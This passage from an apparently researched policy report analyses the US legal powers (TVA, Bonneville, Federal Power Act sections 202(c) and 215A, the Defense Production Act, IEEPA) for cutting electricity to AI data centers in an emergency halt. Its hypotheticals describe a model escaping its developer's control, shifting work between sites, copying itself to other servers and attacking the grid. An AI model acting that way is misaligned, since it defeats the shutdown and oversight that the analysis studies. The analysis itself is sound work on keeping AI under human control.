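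Bonneville could physically cut off some of these sites by opening breakers on its lines, but it could single out a data center only where a line serves that site alone. In Hillsboro or Quincy, the local utility has other sources, so power would reach the data center by another path. Bonneville's transmission customer is the utility or the power seller. Bonneville's terms of service allow it to interrupt deliveries to keep the grid reliable, usually by cutting similar customers in proportion, but they include nothing about how those customers' own customers use the electricity. If the secretary ordered a cutoff anyway, Bonneville's engineers might well comply, and the utility would then claim damages.

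### How Bonneville paid aluminum smelters to shut down

Bonneville once had industrial customers of its own. Aluminum companies built smelters in the Northwest to use federal power during and after the Second World War, and by the 1990s ten smelters there made about 40 percent of the country's aluminum. Smelting uses so much electricity that the smelters were the nearest equivalent of today's AI campuses. Under contracts from 1981, Bonneville could interrupt about a quarter of their load almost whenever it needed the power for others.

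Later contracts gave Bonneville less control. During the West Coast power crisis of 2000–01, drought reduced the dams' output and market prices rose many times over. Kaiser Aluminum stopped production near Spokane and resold its federal power for much more than the metal would have earned. Bonneville protested, but the contract allowed the resale.

New contracts due to start in October 2001 committed Bonneville to supply about 3,000 megawatts more than it could expect to produce. The smelters accounted for roughly half of that shortfall. That April, Bonneville's acting administrator, Steve Wright, warned that rates could rise by 250 percent or more if it had to buy the missing power on the market. He asked the smelters to stay closed for up to two years, and Bonneville paid them to do so. It also paid utilities and farmers to use less power. By the end of June, it had enough agreements to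 hold the first rate increase to 46 percent. Nearly all the smelters were closed that summer, several never reopened, and none is operating today.

Bonneville reduced demand by more than the output of a large nuclear reactor without ordering anyone to disconnect, but this took about three months. It had no contract clause that let it close a smelter for two years, so it had to pay smelters to shut down. TVA's 2022 order took effect within minutes because the utilities had agreed in advance to obey it.

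Paying an AI company to halt would be harder. The smelters could make more from not using electricity than from making aluminum, which is not true of a data center whose tenant pays $150 million a month. A company that believed its model was safe would have no reason to accept an ordinary price, and one that agreed it was dangerous could shut it down without being paid. Bonneville also has no contract with the data centers to buy back, so it would have to pay through the local utilities. Three months is also far too long in an emergency.

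### How much AI computing the federal suppliers could affect

DOE also has three smaller power marketing administrations under the same chain of command as Bonneville. The Western Area Power Administration owns more than 17,000 miles of transmission lines across the Plains and the West, so it could interrupt deliveries in some places. The Southwestern Power Administration has a much smaller network, and the Southeastern Power Administration owns no lines. None of the three has a large AI data center as a retail customer.

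AI data centers in the United States probably had more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by late 2026. SpaceXAI's sites have about 260 megawatts of grid power on record, roughly 1 percent of that. If Musk's claimed gigawatt is real and TVA ends up supplying all the Memphis-area sites, the share could reach about 6 percent. The Electric Power Research Institute estimates that Oregon and Washington used about 8 percent of US data center electricity in 2023. Much of that went to ordinary cloud computing, and a good part was used in places like Hillsboro that Bonneville couldn't isolate.

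On these figures, federal suppliers could affect at most about 15 percent of US AI computing. The sites they could cut off individually from their own control rooms probably account for 1 to 5 percent, and they include the biggest AI data center in the world.

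## Can one emergency order from the energy secretary reach every utility?

The federal government could cut off few AI data centers through TVA and Bonneville, so a multi-site halt would mostly require orders to utilities it doesn't own. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue such orders quickly and alone, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". Chris Wright has used it far more often than earlier energy secretaries. Between January 24 and November 13, 2026, DOE issued 51 numbered orders, plus extensions. They went to grid operators, investor-owned utilities, city utilities, a cooperative, and government power companies in Puerto Rico and Guam.

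None of the orders required a utility to cut off a customer. DOE wanted more electricity from power plants, generators, or customers who could temporarily do without the grid.

### What the secretary can require

The secretary can use section 202(c) during "any war in which the United States is engaged" or after finding that an emergency exists. The emergency can arise from a sudden increase in demand, from a shortage of electricity, generating or transmission equipment, or fuel or water for power plants, or from "other causes". The secretary may then order temporary connections between facilities and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. Interchange means trading power between neighboring systems.

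All of these are ways of supplying electricity, and the section does not expressly let the secretary forbid anyone to use it. A government lawyer who wanted to cut off a data center would probably rely on the word "delivery" and argue that an order to deliver electricity to homes and hospitals implies an order to stop delivering it to someone else. This argument is reasonable during a shortage, when the power that one customer gives up can go to another. It makes little sense on a mild night with plenty of power, because cutting off the data center would not help anyone else.

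Past orders under the section aimed to increase supply, sometimes against a company's wishes. The Federal Power Commission, which held the authority before DOE existed, used it during the Second World War to connect neighboring utilities. In December 2000, during California's power crisis, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered companies with surplus power to sell it to the state's grid operator, although some doubted they would be paid. After the August 2003 blackout, his successor, Spencer Abraham, ordered the operation of a cable under Long Island Sound that a permit dispute had kept idle.

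The time limits on these orders are loose. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) argues that the section allows only temporary orders and leaves long-term planning to the states. In 2015 Congress added a 90-day limit, renewable for up to 90 days at a time, but only for orders that may conflict with environmental law. That limit covers an order to keep an old coal plant running, but probably not an order to disconnect a data center, which would reduce pollution. The disconnection order would then have no fixed expiry date unless the secretary set one.

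### The 2026 orders on backup generation

On January 22, 2026, with a winter storm approaching, Wright wrote to grid operators about using the backup generators at data centers. ERCOT received the first order two days later. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued to PJM in May, shows how these orders work.

PJM applied on Sunday, May 17. Temperatures had reached the nineties unusually early in the year, and PJM had already called back power plants and lines that were out for maintenance. It still expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves at Monday's peak. Wright signed the order on Monday. It has these main parts:

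- **Finding:** Wright determined that an emergency existed in PJM's region because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities "and other causes".
- **Instruction:** PJM could direct data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites to run their backup generators and batteries, whether or not these were synchronized with the grid.
- **Last resort:** PJM could do this only during an Energy Emergency Alert 3, the stage at which grid operators may start cutting off ordinary customers, or just before declaring one.
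- **Local utilities:** PJM could call on transmission owners and distribution companies to carry the order out.
- **Exemptions:** The order did not cover backup power for a critical need, such as at military sites, hospitals, 911 call centers, air traffic control, water treatment plants and gas pipelines.
- **Reporting:** PJM had to notify DOE within a day of using the authority and list every generator it had called on.
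- **Duration:** The order expired just before midnight on May 20. PJM would have had to request a renewal before then.

The speed and reach of this order would be useful in a halt. DOE acted within about a day of the request, and its instructions covered equipment that sits on the customer's side of the meter and belongs to the data center company, not a utility. The exemptions would cause trouble, though, because a cloud campus that hosts military or hospital systems alongside an AI model could claim to be serving a critical need.

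PJM asked DOE to let it move data centers onto their own generators so that it could avoid blacking out homes. The order is not meant to halt computing, and the data centers' computers would keep running throughout. It also requires generators to run when air permits might otherwise have kept them off, which removes a legal obstacle to computing without the grid.

The Department of Energy issued thirteen orders of this type between January and mid-November and extended four of them. Its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) gives the dates.

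| Recipient | New orders | Extensions | In effect, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 1 | 0 | January 24–27 |
| PJM | 7 | 2 | January 26–February 2, May 18–20, June 30–July 7, July 14–21, September 1–8, September 17–18, October 13–16 |
| Duke Energy, in the Carolinas | 3 | 1 | January 26–February 3, September 3–8, September 18–21 |
| SPP | 2 | 1 | July 20–21, July 26–August 10 |

Each order covered one grid operator's region or one company's territory. In January, DOE also sent narrower orders to two Florida public power bodies, letting backup units exceed their pollution limits. DOE sent no backup order to MISO, to the grid operators in California, New York and New England, or to the utilities that serve the large data center clusters around Atlanta and Phoenix.

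DOE can cover several regions at once by signing several orders. On January 26 and 27, orders to ERCOT, PJM and Duke were all in force. Section 202(c) also doesn't limit an order to one region, as long as the secretary finds an emergency everywhere the order applies. Wright's May order cites NERC rules under which every part of the bulk power system has exactly one reliability coordinator. DOE could therefore cover the whole mainland grid by addressing a single order to about a dozen coordinators.

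Data centers have had little practice in obeying these orders. PJM and SPP said in July that they had not used the authority. Both received more orders afterward, but DOE's list gives only the orders and their terms, so it doesn't show whether grid operators then called on any generators. It would be better to learn before a halt how quickly PJM could contact the operators of several hundred data centers, and how many of them would comply.

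### Do these orders bind cooperatives and city utilities?

Section 202(c) doesn't mention the cooperatives and government-owned utilities that section 201(f) exempts, and section 201(b)(2) doesn't list it among the provisions that apply to them despite the exemption.

Congress had a good opportunity to add 202(c) to the list in 2015, when it passed the law that set the 90-day limit. In that law, Congress created the power to issue orders in a grid security emergency and put that power on the list. It also inserted the word "municipality" into 202(d), which covers emergency connections that utilities make on their own initiative. A court would probably infer that Congress knew how to include city utilities in 202(c) and chose not to.

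DOE has long taken the opposite view. Its 1981 regulations for section 202(c) apply to any "entity" that owns equipment for generating, transmitting or distributing power, and they define the term to include government agencies, municipalities and cooperatives. DOE could point out that much of the act applies only to a "public utility", the act's term for the companies FERC regulates, while section 202(c) has no such limit. But since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Ninth Circuit also enforced the exemption strictly in *Bonneville Power Administration v. FERC* (2005), holding that FERC couldn't order refunds from exempt sellers even though they had sold their power in a market that FERC regulated.

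DOE has sent many orders to exempt utilities, but most of the recipients had asked for them. In 2017, the Grand River Dam Authority, an Oklahoma state agency, requested an order letting it keep running a coal unit that didn't meet pollution rules. During the cold weather of January 2026, the Orlando Utilities Commission, the city of Lakeland, the Florida Municipal Power Agency and the city utility in Homestead, Florida, all applied for similar orders. A utility that wants permission to exceed its pollution limits has no reason to question DOE's authority over it. ERCOT, whose grid lies mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, also applied for its January orders.

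Orders that keep a power plant open past its owner's closing date are a better test, and DOE has sent such orders to two utilities that might seem exempt.

On June 4, DOE ordered the city-owned Orlando Utilities Commission to keep a coal unit at its Stanton plant available, and it renewed the order on September 1. In their *Petition for Review*, the Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising and the Sierra Club ask a federal appeals court to review the June order. The utility is not among the petitioners.

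DOE has repeatedly ordered the cooperative power supplier Tri-State and its partners to keep a unit of the Craig coal plant in Colorado available, though the unit had broken down shortly before the first order. According to Rives (2026), Tri-State was the only plant operator to ask DOE to reconsider one of these orders, and it then went to court. But Tri-State is no longer exempt, and its main complaint was that the government was taking private property without paying for it.

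Two of Tri-State's partners, both named in DOE's orders, would be in a stronger position to raise the exemption. Four Colorado cities own the Platte River Power Authority, and the Salt River Project is a public power district in Arizona. Platte River joined Tri-State's request for reconsideration, but that request focused on compensation, not on whether DOE could give orders to a public body.

The question therefore remains open, and an exempt utility could raise it for the first time during an AI emergency. NOVEC's terms of service let the cooperative disconnect a customer when "authorities having jurisdiction" order it, but the dispute would be over whether the energy secretary has jurisdiction over NOVEC.

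DOE could try to get around this by sending its order to the reliability coordinator, as it did in May. PJM would then pass instructions to the utilities, and NERC's standards require even exempt utilities to follow a coordinator's operating instructions. This should work in a shortage. But with no threat to the grid, the instruction would have no reliability purpose, and a cooperative could argue that the standards don't require anyone to follow it.

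### Michigan v. Department of Energy

DOE's repeated use of section 202(c) led to the most important court ruling on it so far. The case concerned J.H. Campbell, the Michigan coal plant that DOE had made Consumers Energy keep open. The plant can produce 1,420 megawatts, according to *DOE Order No. 202-26-39* (2026). Consumers had spent years arranging to close it on May 31, 2025, and replace it with other sources. Michigan's state commission and MISO both approved the plan after finding that the new sources would more than make up for the lost output.

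On May 23, eight days before the closing date, the Department of Energy (DOE) ordered the plant to stay available. DOE's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) repeats the finding behind that order, that parts of the Midwest faced an emergency due to a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities "and other causes". Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) explains that challenges to DOE's orders for other plants waited for the outcome.

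The judges heard the case on May 15, 2026, and spent much of the hearing on what limits the secretary's authority to issue emergency orders. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what kept that authority from being "carte blanche for a very interested energy secretary to skydive into anywhere", Utility Dive reported. Robert Stander, the government's lawyer, replied that DOE must support each order with substantial evidence in proportion to its scope. He called the question difficult because "the statute is open-ended." Rives reports that DOE also claimed sole discretion to decide how much of a shortage is too much.

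The court ruled against DOE on September 11. The decision was unanimous and was the first defeat for this series of orders, according to Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*. Pillard wrote the opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), and gave three main reasons:

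- **The wording.** Pillard read the section's list of causes as describing a serious shortfall in the supply of electricity that someone has to deal with immediately.
- **The place of 202(c) in the act.** Section 202(a) helps utilities and states plan supply together voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets a state or utility ask FERC to order a connection. Because 202(c) comes after both and lets DOE act without a request, the court treated it as the last resort of the three.
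- **The states' role.** For almost a century, states have decided which power plants to build and close. Earlier secretaries had used 202(c) for short crises, such as blackouts from war or extreme weather, and had not used it to replace the states' planning.

The court held that DOE can use the section only when it identifies "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply" and the danger is so pressing that DOE, rather than the states, must respond immediately. The judges vacated the Campbell order because it didn't meet that standard. DOE's reading of "emergency", they wrote, "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

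The ruling binds only the D.C. Circuit, but its practical reach is much wider because the Federal Power Act lets anyone challenging one of these orders choose between that court and the circuit where the utility is based. A data center company that wanted to overturn a disconnection order would very likely choose the D.C. Circuit.

### What DOE did after it lost

On the day of the ruling, DOE ordered the Centralia coal plant in Washington State to stay available for another 90 days. Over the next two weeks it renewed its orders for two plants in Indiana and for Craig. The court had vacated only the first Campbell order, which had expired more than a year earlier, and opponents have to challenge each later order separately.

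On October 26, the last day it could, DOE asked the court to rehear the case. DOE's main argument, according to the Climate Litigation Database, is that the judges were wrong to read section 202(c) as requiring deference to the states. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the request and argued that the ruling limited DOE's powers "at a hard moment for the grid." The court normally withholds its mandate, the document that puts a ruling into effect, until it has dealt with such a request.

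On November 13, DOE issued its seventh order in a row for Campbell. The order runs until February 12, 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). Consumers has now spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open. The environmental groups said they were considering all their legal options, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* (2026).

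An emergency order can remain in effect for a long time before a court rejects it. Consumers obeyed the first Campbell order until it expired, and the judges found it unlawful almost sixteen months after Wright signed it. An emergency halt might need to last only days. The Federal Power Act also requires challengers to ask DOE for a rehearing before going to court, and DOE can take 30 days to respond. DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page for the sixth Campbell order shows that the Michigan attorney general and others requested a rehearing on September 11. DOE let the deadline pass, which counts as a denial, and confirmed the denial in a notice on October 15.

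A disconnection order would probably run into trouble much sooner. Consumers Energy had little reason to refuse, because the act allows a company to recover the costs of obeying, and it joined the lawsuit mainly to protect that right. But a utility that cut off a data center would lose a large customer's payments and might face a claim for damages. The data center's owner could also ask a judge to block the order within hours, without waiting for DOE, by arguing that the harm would be immediate. After the Campbell ruling, that judge would have a recent precedent for doubting DOE's use of the word "emergency".

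### Could a dangerous AI system count as an emergency?

Suppose an AI developer tells the government that it has lost control of a model running in data centers in Virginia, Ohio and Texas. Electricity is plentiful in all three states. The energy secretary orders the local utilities to cut power to each data center, and the data centers' owners go to court.

The government would have a very strong case on one half of the *Michigan* standard. The judges asked why DOE had to act when the states could, and in the Campbell case it had no good answer, because Michigan had already planned for the plant's closure. Here, no single governor could order all three cutoffs, and they would have to happen at nearly the same time if the model could move its work between sites.

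It would fail on the other half, because the harm wouldn't come from inadequate electricity supply. The government's lawyers would cite the words "other causes", which do help if read literally, since the section allows action when an emergency exists because of other causes and doesn't say what kind of emergency. But DOE relied on the same words in its first Campbell order, and the court still read the whole list as about supply. Judges usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and every specific item here is a reason for running short of power. DOE's own 1981 regulations define an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy. DOE could rewrite them, but that would take months, and a court wouldn't have to accept the new definition.

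The government could answer that the Campbell judges were thinking about coal plants and never considered a danger unrelated to supply. A judge who had sworn evidence from the developer might also be very reluctant to order the power restored, at least for the first few days. Such reluctance may be the secretary's most realistic hope, but it depends on the judge's caution, and it would help only if the utilities had already carried out the order.

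The war clause has no list of causes and requires no finding of a shortage. Unlike the TVA Act's takeover clause, it also doesn't say that Congress must have declared the war. It is unsettled whether the clause covers undeclared conflicts, but it would be nearly useless today if it didn't, because Congress last declared war in 1942. A model's escape from an American company would not be a war in any ordinary sense, though an AI-run cyberattack by a country already fighting the United States might be part of one. Even in wartime, the secretary could require only connections and the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity. The federal government used other wartime powers to limit electricity use during the Second World War.

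An AI system that attacked the grid would come closest to meeting the standard. If it disabled power plants or damaged transformers, it would cause a shortage of the kind that section 202(c) lists. The court's wording also covers a risk of inadequate supply, so the secretary might not have to wait for a blackout. Intercepted instructions or malicious code in a utility's control system could be enough if the likely shortfall was substantial and imminent. If the attack threatened several regions at once, the case for DOE action would also be strong.

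The secretary could then order utilities to deliver power to homes and essential services ahead of a named group of data centers, and argue that cutting off the attacker was the best way to protect everyone's supply. The backup orders are a partial precedent, because they also let grid operators take large customers off the grid to protect other people's power. A court would probably accept an order like this for at least a few days.

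The order still wouldn't stop the computers, because the data centers would switch to their own generators. DOE's claim over those generators depends on its power to require "generation", which is very hard to read as a power to forbid it. To shut the generators down, the secretary would need a different law or the agreement of the companies that own them.

If the president declared a grid security emergency during an attack on the grid, the secretary could also use a newer power that expressly covers exempt utilities. DOE then wouldn't have to argue about the exemption while the attack continued.

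## Which other federal powers could impose a nationwide power cut?

The newer power that covers exempt utilities is section 215A of the Federal Power Act. A nationwide federal order could also rest on section 215, which makes reliability standards mandatory, on the Defense Production Act, or on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents mostly use for sanctions. All four apply in Texas, and to the cooperatives and city utilities that FERC mostly can't regulate. But an official would have difficulty justifying an order to cut off a data center under these laws.

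| Power | Who acts | Trigger | Could it stop supply to a named data center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215A | The president, then the energy secretary | An attack or solar storm that harms the grid, or the imminent danger of one | Probably, if that protects the grid |
| Section 215 | NERC and FERC | A risk to the grid's stable operation | Only for grid reasons |
| Defense Production Act | The president or a cabinet secretary | A need of national defense | Possibly, if electricity is scarce |
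| IEEPA | The president | A foreign threat and a declared national emergency | Possibly, if a foreign person has an interest in the property |

### An attack on the grid

Under section 215A, the president first identifies a grid security emergency in writing. The energy secretary can then order whatever emergency measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the grid, without notice or a hearing. The law recognizes two kinds of emergency:

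- A malicious act over electronic networks, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm disrupts the computers and communications that the grid relies on.
- Someone physically attacks critical parts of the grid.

Either must have significant adverse effects on reliability, though an imminent danger is enough.

Unlike section 202(c), section 215A doesn't limit the secretary to ways of supplying electricity, so disconnecting a customer could count as an emergency measure. The secretary can also give orders to any owner, operator or user of critical grid infrastructure. A large data center that takes power from the transmission network is arguably a user, so the secretary could order its owner to shut it down as well as ordering the utility to disconnect it. If an AI system were attacking the grid from that site, the order to the owner could plausibly cover the backup generators too, because the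 attack would continue as long as the computers had power.

The data center's lawyers might argue that a malicious act requires a person with bad intentions, and that nobody told the model to attack anything. The government could answer that the law also covers solar storms, which nobody causes, and that Congress cared about the damage. I expect a court would side with the government during the attack. The lawyers would have a much better case if the model had only copied itself to other companies' servers or stolen money, because neither harms the grid.

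An order under section 215A lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it only if the president makes a new determination. No president declared a grid security emergency in the law's first ten years, so its limits are untested.

### Could a reliability standard do the job?

FERC can direct NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, and it can impose penalties of more than $1 million a day for breaking one. It might therefore seem that a standard could require utilities to disconnect data centers running dangerous AI systems.

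Section 215 makes that very difficult. It defines reliable operation as keeping the grid within its physical limits so that a sudden disturbance doesn't cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. An uncontrolled model in a data center that draws power smoothly isn't such a disturbance, though a cyberattack on the grid is. If FERC approved the standard anyway, it would have no good way to explain to a court what the standard had to do with the grid.

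NERC does have reliability reasons to regulate data centers. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia led data centers' own equipment to switch them to backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Voltage rose, and grid operators had to bring it back down. In September 2025, NERC issued an alert about large loads with recommendations for the companies that plan and run the grid. NERC has three levels of alert: advisories, recommendations and essential actions. Companies that receive a recommendation or an essential action must report how they have responded, but the alert alone doesn't oblige them to do what NERC suggests.

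NERC can enforce its standards only against companies on its registry, which has long consisted of power plant owners, line owners and grid operators. NERC has been planning to register large computing loads as well, which would let it hold data center companies directly responsible for staying connected through disturbances, sharing data and following operating instructions. Changes to the registration rules need FERC's approval.

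A registry would help officials carry out a halt even if NERC never ordered one, because it would give them a national list of large sites and a contact at each, including in Texas and in cooperatives' territory. NERC could also justify a standard requiring remote disconnection equipment, since a data center that behaves erratically can endanger the grid. But the registry would describe only a site's electrical behavior, so officials would have to learn from another source which AI models ran there.

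### How Washington rationed electricity in 1941

The federal government has limited electricity use before, under a law that resembles the Defense Production Act. In 1941, factories making military supplies used up the spare power in the Southeast, which depended on hydroelectric dams. That June, the Federal Power Commission found that an emergency existed and issued ten section 202(c) orders on the same day. The orders required measures such as a new line between utilities in New Orleans and Mississippi, as Klass and Owen recount.

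Despite a declared emergency and a real shortage, the commission only recommended using less electricity, and used its binding power to connect utilities. This is modest evidence against reading section 202(c) as a power to forbid consumption. Time reported that Atlanta stopped night baseball and many towns dimmed their streets while the commission and a large utility company worked out a rationing system.

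Another agency made the limits binding. *Executive Order 8629* had set up the Office of Production Management in January 1941, with a Division of Priorities to decide who got scarce materials first. On October 30 the office issued Limitation Order L-16, which capped electricity use in the Southeast. The Federal Register (1941), the government's official journal, printed the follow-up orders, which show how the cap worked:

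1. Each customer under the order had a base month, and its average daily use in that month was the starting point.
2. Multiplying that average by seven gave a week's use.
3. Multiplying the week's use by a percentage set for the customer's utility gave its weekly quota.

From November 17, customers in most of the region could use up to 100 percent of the power they had used in the base month. The list of utilities included private companies such as Georgia Power, the federal TVA and a county power commission, along with every utility that bought power from them. The federal government didn't ask the state commissions or local boards to act.

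The office also directed power to particular users. On November 6 it told seven private utilities to send about 22 million kilowatt-hours a week, an average of roughly 130 megawatts, to TVA and Georgia Power. The same order told them to supply enough electricity to keep two named metal plants running at capacity. An amendment in late November eased the limits by dropping Duke Power and other Carolina utilities, and the War Production Board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) dates the end of the whole order to January 5, 1942. In February 1945 the War Production Board, which had taken over the work, banned most outdoor advertising lights and shop-window lighting across the country to save coal.

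None of these limits cut off a specific customer, but officials claimed the power to do so for other materials under the same law. An order on chromium in the Federal Register (1941) let the director of priorities decide whether deliveries "to particular persons shall be made or withheld."

### The Defense Production Act

Congress gave the president similar authority in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. Rozenshtein recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. The government has hardly used it since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites.

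For a multi-site halt, the act has several advantages over section 202(c). Its definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the president can use it without a war. It applies to state and local governments as well as companies. A 2012 executive order put the energy secretary in charge of allocating all forms of energy, including electricity. DOE's regulations let it issue directives prohibiting the use of particular materials or facilities, so a directive could cover a data center's diesel generators.

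The act also protects companies from damages for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, and makes it a crime to deliberately disobey one. These provisions would probably give Dominion a stronger legal reason to comply than anything in section 202(c).

The same regulations contain two serious obstacles. DOE's policy is to allocate a resource only when ordinary priority orders, which put defense customers first, can't meet defense needs or would badly disrupt normal supply. DOE also promises not to use allocation to ration at the retail level, which includes a utility's sales to a data center. The secretary could try to waive or rewrite the policy, but would have to justify the change if it were challenged in court.

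The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). The wartime price agency had barred a Washington fuel dealer from receiving oil for a year because it had ignored the rationing rules. The dealer argued that this was a punishment Congress had never authorized. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that a dealer who broke the rules distributed scarce oil badly, so removing it was a way of allocating the oil. The Court warned that the case would be quite different if the agency had cut off the dealer for reasons unrelated to distributing fuel.

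A government lawyer could also cite the War Production Board's 1942 order closing most gold mines, which the Board hoped would move miners to copper and other war metals. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the owners weren't entitled to compensation. So the government can shut down a lawful business completely to free up something scarce. Cutting power to an AI data center during a real shortage, so that military bases and hospitals had enough, would fit this precedent well, but doing so when electricity was plentiful would look much more like the case that the Court distinguished in *Steuart*.

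Computer chips might be a better target than electricity. Advanced chips are scarce, and the act covers services and facilities. The president could order a cloud company to move its chips from the dangerous model to defense work. If the company obeyed, the government wouldn't need to cut power, and the backup generators wouldn't matter.

Recent uses of the act give little indication of whether it could support halting power to data centers. On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed determinations under it on the grid, natural gas, coal and petroleum. *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid* (Northey and Marshall, 2026) reports that these let DOE spend existing congressional funding on equipment such as transformers. The determinations concern funding and don't allocate electricity.

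The dispute with Anthropic is more relevant. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act because Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein argues that whether the act applies depends on what the government demands. Its power to require priority access to an existing product is well established. Making a company retrain its model looks more like ordering a product it doesn't make, which the act doesn't clearly allow. He thinks the act's broad allocation language arguably favors the government when it only wants to change the terms of an existing service.

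A halt would take something away from a company, so it wouldn't raise the question of whether the company could be forced to make a new product. But Rozenshtein's warning about the major questions doctrine would still apply. Under this doctrine, courts are skeptical of officials who claim vast power from vague wording. He also expects a company that received an order to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days.

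The act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The extension that Rozenshtein cites ran through September 2026, so an order issued now would depend on a later renewal. Congress has missed the deadline before, including in October 1990, as the United States prepared for the Gulf War.

### Foreign threats and sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the most natural law for targeting a specific person or company. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, he can block property and prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Treasury officials do this by putting people and companies on a sanctions list. If a data center's owner were listed, the utility could no longer sell it power, and fuel companies could no longer deliver diesel. The ban would apply equally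 to Dominion, NOVEC and a utility in Texas.

The threat has to come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A model that an American company trained and lost control of within the country wouldn't ordinarily qualify. The government would have a better argument if foreign hackers had stolen the model, or if copies running abroad were attacking American companies. The government would also have to show a foreign interest in the property, which is easy for a foreign-owned data center but hard for a domestic one whose only foreign connection is a few customers.

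In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to use IEEPA to bar companies from providing app store distribution, internet hosting and other services to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the ban, largely because IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict the exchange of informational materials. An AI developer would argue that its model's answers are informational too. Cutting electricity is less direct than removing an app from a store, but the developer would say that the effect is the same.

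In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA doesn't include the power to impose tariffs. IEEPA does expressly let the president prohibit transactions, which limits the ruling's effect on a halt. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Still, treating an American company's accident as a "foreign threat" would require the kind of generous reading that the Court had just refused.

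### What Washington can't make the states do

If one of these powers applied, the federal order would override conflicting state law. Dominion wouldn't have to wait out the ten days' notice that Virginia law requires, and an approved tariff wouldn't excuse it from obeying. But the Constitution prevents the federal government from ordering a state commission or governor to issue the disconnection order.

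In the leading case, *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress couldn't require local sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers, because it can't force state and local officers to run a federal program. Lawyers call this the anti-commandeering rule.

An earlier case about electricity gives Congress slightly more room. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), also decided 5–4, the Court upheld a law that made state commissions consider federal proposals on electricity rates and resolve disputes between utilities and small power producers. The states didn't have to adopt the proposals, and the commissions were already hearing disputes of that kind. Congress could therefore probably require state commissions to consider a plan for disconnecting dangerous AI data centers, but it couldn't require them to approve one.

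The federal government can always ask states to reduce electricity use. In 1941, Roosevelt urged southeastern governors to adopt daylight saving time to save electricity. According to CQ Researcher, Alabama, Tennessee, Mississippi and the Carolinas did so within weeks, while Florida and Georgia refused. Florida's governor thought his state had plenty of power, and Georgia's governor expected the change to cause too much confusion.

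City utilities raise a harder question because their dispatchers are local government employees. A data center's lawyers could argue that ordering Santa Clara's staff to cut off a customer is much like ordering a sheriff to check a gun buyer. The government has a good reply in *Reno v. Condon* (2000), where the Court upheld a federal privacy law covering both states and private companies because it regulated them as owners of data. An order to every utility serving a listed data center would similarly treat Santa Clara as a seller of electricity. An order that singled out city utilities would be easier to attack. The reasoning in *Condon* should also cover ERCOT, even though Texas courts treat it as part of the state government for immunity purposes.

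### What Congress could change

Congress could remove most of these doubts, because it can regulate utilities and data centers directly. But the bills closest to the subject, including the AI Kill Switch Act, focus on AI developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program at DOE. Developers that deployed an advanced system without taking part would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The program would give DOE information about dangerous models, but no new power to disconnect the data centers that house them.

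A law that did authorize power cuts would need to cover at least these points:

- **Trigger:** a named official certifies that an AI system is out of control and poses a serious danger, whether or not electricity is short.
- **Coverage:** the order binds every utility and grid operator, including exempt utilities and ERCOT, and the owners of on-site and backup generation.
- **Protection:** a company that obeys doesn't owe damages, as under the Defense Production Act.
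- **Limits:** the order expires after a set period unless the president renews it, and the data center's owner can quickly challenge it in court.

The simplest legislation might add an AI emergency to the definition of a grid security emergency in section 215A, which already covers exempt utilities and has a 15-day limit. It would also have to allow orders for reasons other than grid reliability.

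AI companies would have reason to fear such a law. In February the defense secretary threatened to use emergency powers against one developer in a dispute over contract terms. If an official could certify an AI emergency on secret evidence, without prompt court review, the government might next threaten to cut off a developer's power.

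## How long would it take to cut power at several sites?

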